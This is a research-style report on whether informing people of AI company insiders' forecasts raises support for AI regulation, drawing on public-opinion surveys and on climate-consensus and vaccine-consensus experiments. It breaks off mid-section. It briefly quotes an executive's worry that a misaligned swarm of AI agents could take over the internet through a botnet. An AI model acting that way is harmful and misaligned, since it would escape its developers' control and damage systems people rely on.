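# How informing the public about insider AI forecasts affects support for regulation

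## What AI insiders predict, what the public expects and how effects are measured

Some people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models expect AI to remake the economy within a few years. Some also think it could kill everyone. Most people learn about AI from other sources. Public opinion researchers and campaigners for AI regulation want to know whether people worry more when they learn what these employees expect, and whether they then want governments to act.

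Learning that AI insiders fear the technology they are building does not necessarily increase public support for regulation. Some people may become fearful too and want rules, but others may dismiss the warning as advertising, may have been worried already, or may believe that nothing can stop what insiders predict. Researchers have to measure how often each of these responses occurs.

An *insider forecast* is a prediction about AI's progress or dangers by someone who works, or recently worked, at a company building the most capable models. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many timelines concern *transformative AI*, which is AI that could change the economy and society on a very large scale, for example by doing most human jobs.

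### Who counts as an insider

AI insiders include chief executives, the researchers under them, and people who have recently left, and their incentives differ. An executive's forecast can also serve as a pitch to investors. Staff researchers have less reason to promote the company but still work for it. Former employees can speak more freely but no longer see the company's unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had quit AI companies with similar warnings before. In September 2026, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the person leaving, which was new.

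Some people are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Two years after leaving, he is probably better described as a well-informed outsider.

Academic experts and professional forecasters are, on the whole, more cautious than AI insiders. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The gap was still wide in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters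 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens at all, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

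Insiders also disagree with one another. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) says that some company researchers expect automated AI research sooner than his own group does, and that many other researchers expect it later. The insiders who make news may not be typical of their colleagues. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to checking this by surveying research and engineering staff, drawn at random within companies that develop or apply frontier models, between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included only 27 of these staff, and most analyses pooled them with 25 policy specialists as "AI experts". The middle half of that pooled group gave a probability of between 5% and 20% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

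That looks modest compared with the headlines, but the scenario also requires very capable robots, so someone who expects excellent software and clumsy robots would give it a lower probability. The answers also predate the summer of 2026, when several insiders say progress sped up. It would be rash to infer from 27 people that company staff are calm, or to attribute to AI insiders in general a forecast that three of them have made.

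### Insider forecasts current in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, contains the best-known date, a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward this target but attached no probability to it. It also reported that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In the same post, OpenAI cautioned that AI research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably be slower than the company's measures of coding activity suggest.

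Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that if AI's scaling laws, the observed pattern that more computing power yields more capable models, hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). In a September essay calling for a slowdown, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

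*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects statements Anthropic researchers made on the night of 8 September. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

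In a forecast from outside the AI companies, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches roughly this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was an outside evaluator's estimate, made with access to internal data, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate.

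These statements differ in kind and should not be treated alike. OpenAI announced a goal, Amodei made one conditional prediction and voiced one worry, and of these insiders, only Hubinger gave a probability with a deadline. A survey that changed "aims to build by March 2028" to "predicts by March 2028" would test a claim that OpenAI did not make. VandeHei and Allen call the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argue that ignoring them would be reckless.

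### What the public expects

Telling people that AI insiders forecast an early date can change their minds only if they expected a later one, and it seems that for years they did not.

*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two surveys of Americans. The first was a pilot run in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Respondents gave a median 44% chance that AI with the intelligence of an average human would exist by 2027. In the larger survey that followed, of 2,000 Americans, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2028. AI experts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, under a somewhat stricter definition. The public therefore expected human-level AI decades sooner than the experts did,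 and its date is now close to what the more aggressive forecasters expect.

The public doesn't deserve too much credit for this, since people may choose answers near 50% when they have no idea. But it means that a message about short timelines would have corrected little in 2018, at least for the typical respondent.

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which tracks US opinion on AI, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two. The researchers didn't define these terms, so some respondents may have been thinking of a good chatbot.

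For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take a survey between June and October 2024 and got 1,026 responses. They first asked whether AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Of those who answered, 71.6% said it would not, and only about 13% expected it within ten years. On superintelligent machines beyond human control, 66% said never and just under 10% said within ten years.

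The difference between the 2018 American and 2024 Swedish results may come from how the questions were asked, rather than from a change in opinion over time or a difference between the two publics. The American researchers asked for a probability by a given year, while the Swedish researchers first asked people to choose between "will" and "will not", so anyone who leaned towards doubt was counted as a "never". What the question asks about also matters. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI experts surveyed by other researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of every occupation at 2116, about seventy years later. The Swedish question resembles the one about occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing and anchoring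 (the pull of whatever number a question suggests) among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and there is no reason to think that laypeople are immune to these effects.

In newer surveys, all groups answer the same questions, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public also expected AI to have a smaller impact on society by 2040, and had barely revised that view in nine months, while superforecasters had noticeably raised their estimates. A few months earlier, however, Karger and colleagues found that the public gave their "rapid" scenario a higher average probability (18.1%) than economists (14.0%)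 or superforecasters (12.6%) did.

These answers suggest that the public's expectations lag behind insiders' forecasts on concrete milestones, such as AI doing a day's programming or automating every job, but do not clearly lag on vague ones. All of the answers predate the warnings of September 2026.

### Three gaps that a message might close

The date is only one thing the public might have wrong. It helps to separate it from two others.

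The *date gap* is the difference between when people expect powerful AI and when insiders do. It exists for only some questions, and it may matter less than it seems, because people can object to the pace of AI without having a date in mind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in an October poll, while 8% chose "too slow".

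The *danger gap* concerns how bad people think the outcome could be. The public seems worried. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The public is also less optimistic than the average expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42.0% of the public.

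Still, asking whether people are concerned doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may well be concerned, and would learn something from Hubinger's estimate of one in ten. The public may also fear different things than insiders do. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, read the poll as showing that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

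The remaining gap, the *insider-belief gap*, is between what insiders believe and what people think they believe. Someone can regard AI as dangerous but think that its builders are unworried, or that they talk about doom to sell their product. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon claims nearly the opposite, that executives tone down their fears for the press. The surveys above measured what people expect of AI, not what they think its makers expect, so the size of this gap is unknown. It may be the largest of the three. News of an insider forecast addresses it most directly, because a report that Hubinger said "more than 10%" correctly tells people what he said whether or not his forecast is right.

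Researchers studying other topics have tried to close similar gaps with a *consensus message*, a short statement of how many experts agree on a claim. The message is meant to raise *perceived consensus*, the share of experts a person thinks agree. This is hard to do for AI insiders, because honestly stating that "x% of AI company researchers believe" something requires a representative count of them, which a sample of 27 does not provide.

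### How a survey experiment works

If people who have heard insider forecasts favoured regulation more than people who have not, this would show very little about the forecasts' effect, because those who have heard them also follow the news more closely and may already have been worried. GovAI's chapter presents a similar difficulty. In its 2018 data, expecting a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence correlated strongly (0.69) with supporting its development. Expectations may drive support, or people who like technology may give positive answers to both questions.

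A *survey experiment* gets round this by deciding at random who reads what. Take an invented example with 2,000 adults. A computer assigns 1,000 of them to read a paragraph about an insider forecast and the other 1,000 to read a paragraph of equal length about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question: should the government require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model? In the unrelated-text group 620 people say yes, or 62%. In the forecast group 660 do, or 66%. The *treatment effect* is the difference:

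66% − 62% = 4 percentage points

Participants were randomly assigned to read one of the texts, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, party and earlier worries. The text is then the only systematic difference between them.

Chance can still produce a gap by itself, of course. The standard error of this difference, a measure of how much it would bounce around if one repeated the study, is

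√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from just below zero to about 8 points. So even 2,000 people are not quite enough to rule out that the paragraph did nothing. With 4,000 people and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 1 to 7 points. Small studies that report "no effect" on policy views have often just failed to detect a modest one.

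Researchers who use rating scales usually report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. The 4 points above equal about 0.08 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

The treatment effect is also an average, so it can hide movement in both directions. The same 4 points could mean that the text persuaded 40 people in the forecast group and put off nobody, or that it persuaded 100 and put off 60. Movement away from the position a message promotes is called *backlash*, and detecting it in a particular group requires analysing that group separately.

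High initial support also limits how much a message can raise it, which is called a *ceiling effect*. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so no message could raise support on that question by more than 14 points, and the remaining people are presumably the hardest to persuade. If a forecast doesn't raise support on such a question, that is little evidence about whether people took it seriously.

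High baseline support can partly reflect question wording. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108% because some people agree with whatever the question proposes.

### From hearing a forecast to supporting a rule

For an insider forecast to raise support for regulation in the way campaigners imagine, a person has to hear it, believe it, worry more as a result, think action would help, and then support a particular rule. The Sentience Institute's researchers skipped most of these steps when they wrote that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect greater support for AI legislation. They may be right, but each step needs its own evidence.

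Participants in a survey experiment see the forecasts because researchers pay them to read a paragraph that most people would otherwise scroll past. The measured effect is therefore likely larger than the effect the same words would have as one headline among hundreds.

Whether people believe a forecast depends partly on whether they trust the forecaster, so they are less likely to believe one they suspect is hype. Those who do believe in a short timeline could reasonably be delighted rather than worried, because insiders also predict large benefits. The OpenAI post that gives the March 2028 date presents automated research as a way to improve human welfare, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

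Worry leads to support only if people have some *perceived efficacy*, the belief that an action would work and that they can take it. Without it, a frightening forecast may produce *fatalism*, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. People with similar expectations can also want quite different policies. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median member of the public gave almost the same forecast for economic growth in 2030. But only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee and only 37.4% supported a universal basic income, while the public favoured both.

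Losses at each link add up quickly. Imagine 100 people who read an insider forecast. Fifty find it credible, 20 of those become more worried, and 12 of the 20 think a law could help. If 8 of the 12 already supported the law, the forecast has added 4 supporters, the 4 points in the example above. A message can therefore change many people's beliefs about AI but barely change support for regulation in a poll. This scheme simplifies, because people can skip links. Someone might back a safety law because they dislike technology companies, without believing the forecast. People can also support a law in a survey without giving anything up, so researchers have to separately measure *issue priority*, which is how much the issue weighs against others when people vote.

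No published experiment appears to have shown randomly chosen people the forecasts of AI company insiders and then measured their support for safety regulation. The closest experiments, on AI timelines and warnings of AI catastrophe, used different speakers or measured different outcomes. Studies of climate change and vaccines are relevant only by analogy, but researchers in those fields have spent much longer telling people what experts think and recording how they respond.

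## Climate research: does learning that scientists agree change policy views?

For more than a decade, researchers have tested what happens when people read that "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". The statement is a good test case because it is short, true and new to most people. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which only 12% of Americans estimated agreement among scientists at 90% or higher.

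Telling people that climate scientists agree clearly changes what they think scientists believe. It changes their own beliefs about climate change much less, and its effect on support for action is so small that researchers have argued for years about whether it exists.

### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and his co-authors proposed the *gateway belief model* to explain how telling people that scientists agree could affect their views on policy. In the model, the message first raises perceived consensus, which is people's estimate of how many scientists agree. This makes them worry more and makes them surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. Those changes then raise their support for action. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message affects the other views only by changing it. In the 2015 version of the theory, someone who reads the message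 but keeps their old estimate of scientific agreement should not change any other view either.

Raising people's estimate of how many scientists agree is easier than changing their own beliefs, since they only have to accept a number. To change their own beliefs, they have to assume that experts are usually right and that a view is more likely to be correct if most experts share it. These are sensible rules of thumb for anyone without the time to study atmospheric physics. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, also argue that people can revise their view of what scientists think without giving up any part of their political identity, so this first step is easy even for those who dislike climate policy.

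The 2015 experiment had 1,104 American participants, recruited online to match national quotas. The researchers randomly assigned them to 11 groups. Ten groups saw some version of the 97% message, in plain text, as a pie chart or as a metaphor, and the eleventh saw unrelated entertainment news. Everyone answered the same five questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100:

- what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening
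- how strongly they themselves believe that climate change is happening
- how much of it humans cause, assuming that it is happening
- how worried they are
- whether people should be doing more or less to reduce it

In the model, "support for public action" means the answer to the last question. This is a weak measure of policy views because the question doesn't mention a law, a tax or even a government. Someone who opposes every carbon tax but wants people to drive less could answer 100.

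### How the effect shrinks at each link

For each link in the model, the researchers estimated a *path coefficient*, the average change in one variable when the variable before it rises by one unit. In the 2015 data, the coefficient from perceived consensus to worry was 0.07, so people whose estimate of scientific agreement rose by 10 points became about 0.7 points more worried.

To get the effect along a whole route, one multiplies the coefficients on it. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points, and the coefficient from worry to support was 0.19, so the route that runs through worry alone contributes

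12.8 × 0.07 × 0.19 ≈ 0.17 points of support.

The *indirect effect* is the sum of these products over every route from the message to support. Let *a* be the effect of the message on perceived consensus. Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be the effects of perceived consensus on the belief that climate change is happening, on the belief that humans cause it, and on worry. The two beliefs also feed worry, with coefficients *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the two beliefs and worry affect support with coefficients *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Then

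indirect effect = *a* × [*b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂ + (*b*₃ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂) × *s*₃]

With the published numbers, the change at each link is as follows.

| Link | Calculation | Change in points (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | measured directly | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.54 × 0.07 + 1.92 × 0.13 | 1.25 |
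| Support for action | 1.54 × 0.08 + 1.92 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 | 0.51 |

Only about 4% of a change in perceived scientific agreement carries through the chain to support. With these coefficients, even a person who went from thinking that no climate scientist agrees to thinking that all of them do would increase their support by just 4 points out of 100.

The 2019 replication was much larger. It split 6,301 Americans almost equally between a message group and a control group that did a word-sorting task. The researchers hid the purpose of the study by including questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and Star Wars, and told participants that the 97% statement had been chosen at random from a large database of media statements. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 points in the control group.

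This time van der Linden and his co-authors reported standardised coefficients, which measure every change in standard deviations. The coefficient from the message to perceived consensus was 0.40. From there to support, the routes through belief and worry add up to

0.13 × 0.03 + 0.22 × 0.04 + 0.13 × 0.20 ≈ 0.04

where the 0.13 in the last product is the total effect of perceived consensus on worry. Multiplying by 0.40 gives about 0.016. But the researchers also found a direct path of 0.06 from perceived consensus to support, which adds 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024. So roughly 60% of the effect on support bypassed belief and worry altogether, although the 2015 theory had said that none of it would.

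van der Linden and colleagues take the direct path as a sign that perceived consensus and support are more tightly linked than they had thought. It could equally mean that the model leaves out whatever is really doing the work. People might, for example, infer from "97% of scientists agree" that scientists want action, and defer to them on that too.

In both experiments, worry had by far the largest coefficient on support (0.19 and 0.20), and the two beliefs had little influence of their own. If worry causes support, a message that frightened people directly would increase support for regulation more than one that only informed them. Whether the link is causal matters a good deal here because AI insiders' forecasts are often frightening.

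### The dispute over mediation

*Mediation* is the statistical term for an effect that works through an intermediate variable. Here, the message is supposed to affect support by changing how worried people are. The researchers randomly assigned the message but not worry, which is difficult to assign. Comparing the two groups therefore shows how the message affected worry and support, but not whether the worry produced the support.

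The problem can be written in two lines:

change in worry = *a* × message + *u*

change in support = *b* × change in worry + *v*

*u* and *v* stand for everything else that shifts a person's answers between the first and second round of questions. A regression gives the true *b* only if *u* and *v* are uncorrelated. Otherwise it gives *b* + cov(*u*, *v*)/var(*u*), which can be well above zero even when *b* is zero. Suppose some participants, asked about climate change for the second time in one sitting, start to feel that they ought to care and mark everything a little higher. Their worry and support will rise together, and the rise in support will appear in the regression as an effect of worry.

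Answers do change for reasons other than the message. In the 2019 replication, worry rose by 0.28 on a seven-point scale among people who saw the 97% statement, but it also rose by 0.18 among those who only sorted words.

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, made this objection to the 2015 study after reanalysing its data. He had his own theory to defend, that people accept or reject what experts say according to the loyalties of their cultural group. He pointed out that the only arrow from the message in the statistical model led to perceived consensus. Every later coefficient was estimated from all 1,104 participants together, including those who had read about Star Wars, so he considered it merely a correlation.

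Kahan then compared the message and control groups on each question, which he thought the original paper should have done. Support for action rose 2.1 points more in the message group (*p* = 0.11), and belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences in worry and in belief about human causes were significant, but the message explained less than 1% of the variation in either. By his calculation, the data on support were nine times more consistent with no effect than with the effect in the original paper's model.

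van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that mediation does not require a significant overall effect on the final outcome. Effects far down a chain are small and hard to detect, and social psychologists often find an indirect effect without an overall one. Their control group had been tiny as well, at 115 people against 989 who saw a message. They had originally included arrows from the message to every variable, they said, and dropped them because the extra arrows added nothing once the model accounted for perceived consensus. They also denied that the later links were ordinary correlations, since every variable in the model was a change within the same person over the course of the experiment. They put the indirect effect on support at 0.50 points with a standard error of 0.12, which matches the 0.51 calculated above.

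Kahan's 2.1-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.7 points. That range includes both zero and the half point that the model predicts, so the plain comparison was too imprecise to show whether the message had raised support. The model's estimate looks ten times as precise because it assumes that the later links are causal, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

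The replication answered part of Kahan's critique. It had balanced groups and nearly six times as many people, and the message group moved further than the control group on all five questions, including support. Kahan had already objected that inflating a sample to reach statistical significance is poor practice. Significance doesn't make an effect important, but a larger sample is the right way to measure a small effect, as long as researchers also report the effect's size.

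His objection to the later links still stands, and van der Linden and colleagues largely concede it. They wrote in 2019 that they could not fully establish that changes in belief cause higher support, because researchers would first have to manipulate those beliefs in separate experiments. Measuring changes within each person rules out stable differences between people, such as party loyalty, as an explanation, but not other things that shift during the survey. The title of *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* suggests that the same concern has come up in vaccine research.

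Participants may also have just been repeating the number they had read. Kahan found that nearly a third of the people who saw the message answered exactly 97%. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* found that the message still improved people's estimates when every answer at or near 97% was treated as parroting. Participants who answered 97% also said they found the message more persuasive, and changed their own beliefs slightly more, than participants who gave another number. One would expect the reverse if they had only been reciting. Most people seem to learn something from the message.

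### Larger and more varied tests

van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 randomised experiments, of which 33 were about climate change, 8 about genetically modified food and 2 about vaccines. They measured effects in standard deviations. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. Results for perceived consensus varied enormously between experiments. The authors' calculations imply that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than one standard deviation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular message. They did not analyse worry or policy support.

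A second meta-analysis, by Rode and colleagues (2022), covered 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and combined several kinds of climate attitudes. Consensus messages moved these attitudes by 0.09 standard deviations. Rode and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether conservatives would react against the messages, but they found no significant difference in effect by party.

Most of these experiments took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents and randomly gave them the classic 97% message, a longer version or a control text. The samples were not representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas. Participants' initial estimates of scientific agreement were also closer to 97%, averaging about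 85%, compared with 67% in the American replication.

The classic message raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, the belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, the belief that humans cause it by 0.10 and worry by 0.05. Its estimated effect on support was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.08. The researchers describe this as weak evidence against an effect. They calculated that the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it increased support.

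The American replication reported effects around twice as large or more at every step, but much of that difference comes from the unit. Van der Linden and his co-authors divided each effect by the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers, whereas Većkalov and her co-authors compared answers after the message. Most people barely change their answers within one survey, so the first method divides by a smaller number and gives a bigger result. Dividing the American differences by the standard deviation of the answers themselves makes the figures more comparable. For support, the message group gained 0.08 scale points more than the control group, and the standard deviation of answers was 1.55, so the effect is about 0.05 standard deviations.

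| Experiment | Perceived consensus | Belief (happening; human-caused) | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues, United States, as published | 0.88 | 0.14; 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| The same data, divided by the spread of answers | 0.73 | 0.07; 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06; 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When expressed in the same units, the two experiments' results differ little except on perceived consensus. The American estimate of the effect on support, 0.05 standard deviations, is well inside the international confidence interval. With about 3,500 people in each group, an ordinary significance test would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small. The results are better read as showing an effect on support between zero and about 0.08 standard deviations than as showing that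 the message works in America but not elsewhere. If opinion were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, 0.05 standard deviations would equal roughly 2 percentage points.

Newer studies mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus* (van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues) reports gains across the globe in perceived consensus and in belief in human-caused climate change, which supports the first steps in the chain from perceived consensus to policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants to estimate the whole chain at once, and found significant downstream effects on belief, worry and support for public action.

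This is the best evidence so far that the message affects support at all, but it deserves some caution. Van der Linden is a co-author. The 2019 replication is presumably one of the nine studies, and if so, it supplies nearly half of the participants. The estimate also comes from a path model, so pooling more studies makes it more precise but doesn't show that worry causes support.

These results concern the general question of whether people should do more. Consensus messages have had less effect on support for actual policies. Kahan cites experiments by Deryugina and Shurchkov and by Bolsen and Druckman in which the messages did not increase support for policies to limit climate change. Većkalov and her co-authors conclude that a single message seems insufficient to change preferences on major policy topics, and the other trials do not contradict this.

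### How long the effect lasts

Nearly all these researchers measured opinion within minutes of showing people the message. The 2022 meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and his co-authors covered only immediate effects. In 2019, van der Linden and his co-authors were still calling for research on how quickly the effect decays.

Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) has the only long follow-up in this literature that bears directly on the question. According to Kahan, Americans who saw a message about the scientific consensus immediately gave a higher probability that human activity was causing climate change. Six months later, their estimates no longer differed significantly from those they gave before the message. Their support for climate policies had not risen at either point. This is only one study, and a nonsignificant difference doesn't rule out a small lasting effect. But it would be surprising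 if a sentence read once in an online survey still shaped people's views half a year later.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggested in 2015 that an organised campaign would repeat the message of scientific consensus many times through a variety of trusted messengers. Climate advocates had already been publicising the consensus for years, yet in 2014 only 12% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or more. In their reply to Kahan, van der Linden and colleagues give the figure for 2017 as 13%. They also cite state-level surveys in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change rose together over six years. This is encouraging for their theory, but many other events in that period may also explain the rise.

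Part of the explanation may be that people outside a survey also hear that scientists disagree. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, researchers showed some participants the 97% message next to a real petition claiming that scientists do not agree. The petition removed most of the message's effect. Warning people in advance about such misleading claims preserved up to two-thirds of it. In 2025, van der Linden and co-authors reanalyzed two American online studies, with 207 and 755 participants, and found that misinformation can also lower perceived consensus and, in turn, support for action.

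### From agreement on a fact to a forecast about AI

The 97% message reports agreement about something that is already happening, while an AI timeline is a prediction, so people have good reason to treat them differently. Decades of measurements support climate scientists' agreement that humans are warming the planet. AI researchers who agree that their systems will automate research by 2028 may all be extrapolating from the same few trends, and nobody can check their forecast until then. Agreement among forecasters is still evidence, but consensus is a less reliable sign of correctness for predictions, and AI insiders disagree with one another anyway.

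The first link of the gateway model probably carries over well. If people can learn what climate scientists think from a single sentence, they can learn what Anthropic's researchers think the same way. Getting people to adopt the researchers' views should be harder. No climate experiment tests this directly, because all of the messages above concern the present state of the climate.

However, the content of insider warnings could give them a larger effect. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree doesn't mention harm, so people have to work out for themselves why they should worry. An Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at more than 10% states the harm directly. If worry does drive support, such a forecast could bypass the weak early links and increase support more per reader than the 97% message did.

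Većkalov and her co-authors came closest to testing a warning of this type. Their longer message added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, which is a judgement about how serious the problem is. It raised people's estimates of how many experts think so by 0.23 standard deviations. But it did no more than the classic message to increase worry, support or even the belief that climate change is a crisis.

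One explanation Većkalov and colleagues offer is that participants already knew. Beforehand, they guessed on average that 84% of experts saw a crisis, so the message that 88% do had only 4 points to correct. Another is that 88% may sound like too much disagreement to persuade anyone. If the message failed because people already knew, news of AI insiders' fears could still work, provided that the public underestimates those fears, which nobody has measured. If it failed because 88% was too low, such news is unlikely to work, since no count of AI insiders shows anything near 88% agreement on a date or on the danger.

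*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik and colleagues, 2024), a nationally representative experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that people who read about the climate consensus learn about the scientists as well as from them, and that the message works partly by changing how credible the scientists seem. Climate scientists gain little from frightening the public, but someone who reads that AI researchers fear their own product has to decide whether the researchers are honest, reckless or trying to promote it.

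The climate results also give a rough idea of how many people an AI experiment would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on support of 0.05 standard deviations, the size of the American climate effect, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. To detect an effect twice that size, they would still need nearly 1,600 per group.

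## Vaccine research: when telling people what doctors think changes behaviour

Climate researchers mostly measured survey answers given minutes after people read a message, but vaccine researchers can also check whether people got vaccinated. In a Czech trial, people who learned how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines were about 4 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study. No one has clearly replicated that result, and insider AI forecasts lack most of the conditions that made it possible.

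### The Czech trial

*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) began with a survey of Czech doctors in February 2021. The Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join, contacted the 70% of members it could reach electronically, and 9,650 of them (24%) answered. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 9% didn't know and 2% distrusted them. About 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Because the response rate was low, doctors who favoured vaccination may have been overrepresented, but 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated without being legally required to.

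In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that 50% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and about nine in ten people guessed too low. Most people thought that doctors were divided, so the public was not split into two camps with opposite views of what doctors believed. The researchers suspect that journalists gave this impression by pairing each supporter of the vaccines with a sceptic, but they could not test this.

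On 15 March 2021 the researchers randomly picked 1,050 of these people and showed them three charts of the doctors' answers, each with a short written summary. The other 1,051 saw nothing about doctors. Both groups kept answering a survey about life in the pandemic, which ran for 12 waves until the end of November.

Only 9% of the sample had been vaccinated in March, and most of the others were not eligible for weeks or months, so the gap in vaccination rates between the groups opened slowly. It reached 4 to 5 percentage points in July, when every adult could get a vaccine, and then stayed about the same through a severe COVID-19 wave in November. The control group had still not caught up by then, so the charts did more than persuade people to get vaccinated earlier. In the autumn, people who had seen the charts were also about 4 points more likely to say they wanted a booster.

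Participants reported their own vaccinations, and those who had seen the charts might have felt some pressure to say they had been vaccinated. The researchers therefore had a second survey company ask the same people about their vaccinations without mentioning the first survey. Of the 1,672 who answered, two contradicted their earlier answers, one from each group.

### The correction was smaller than it looks

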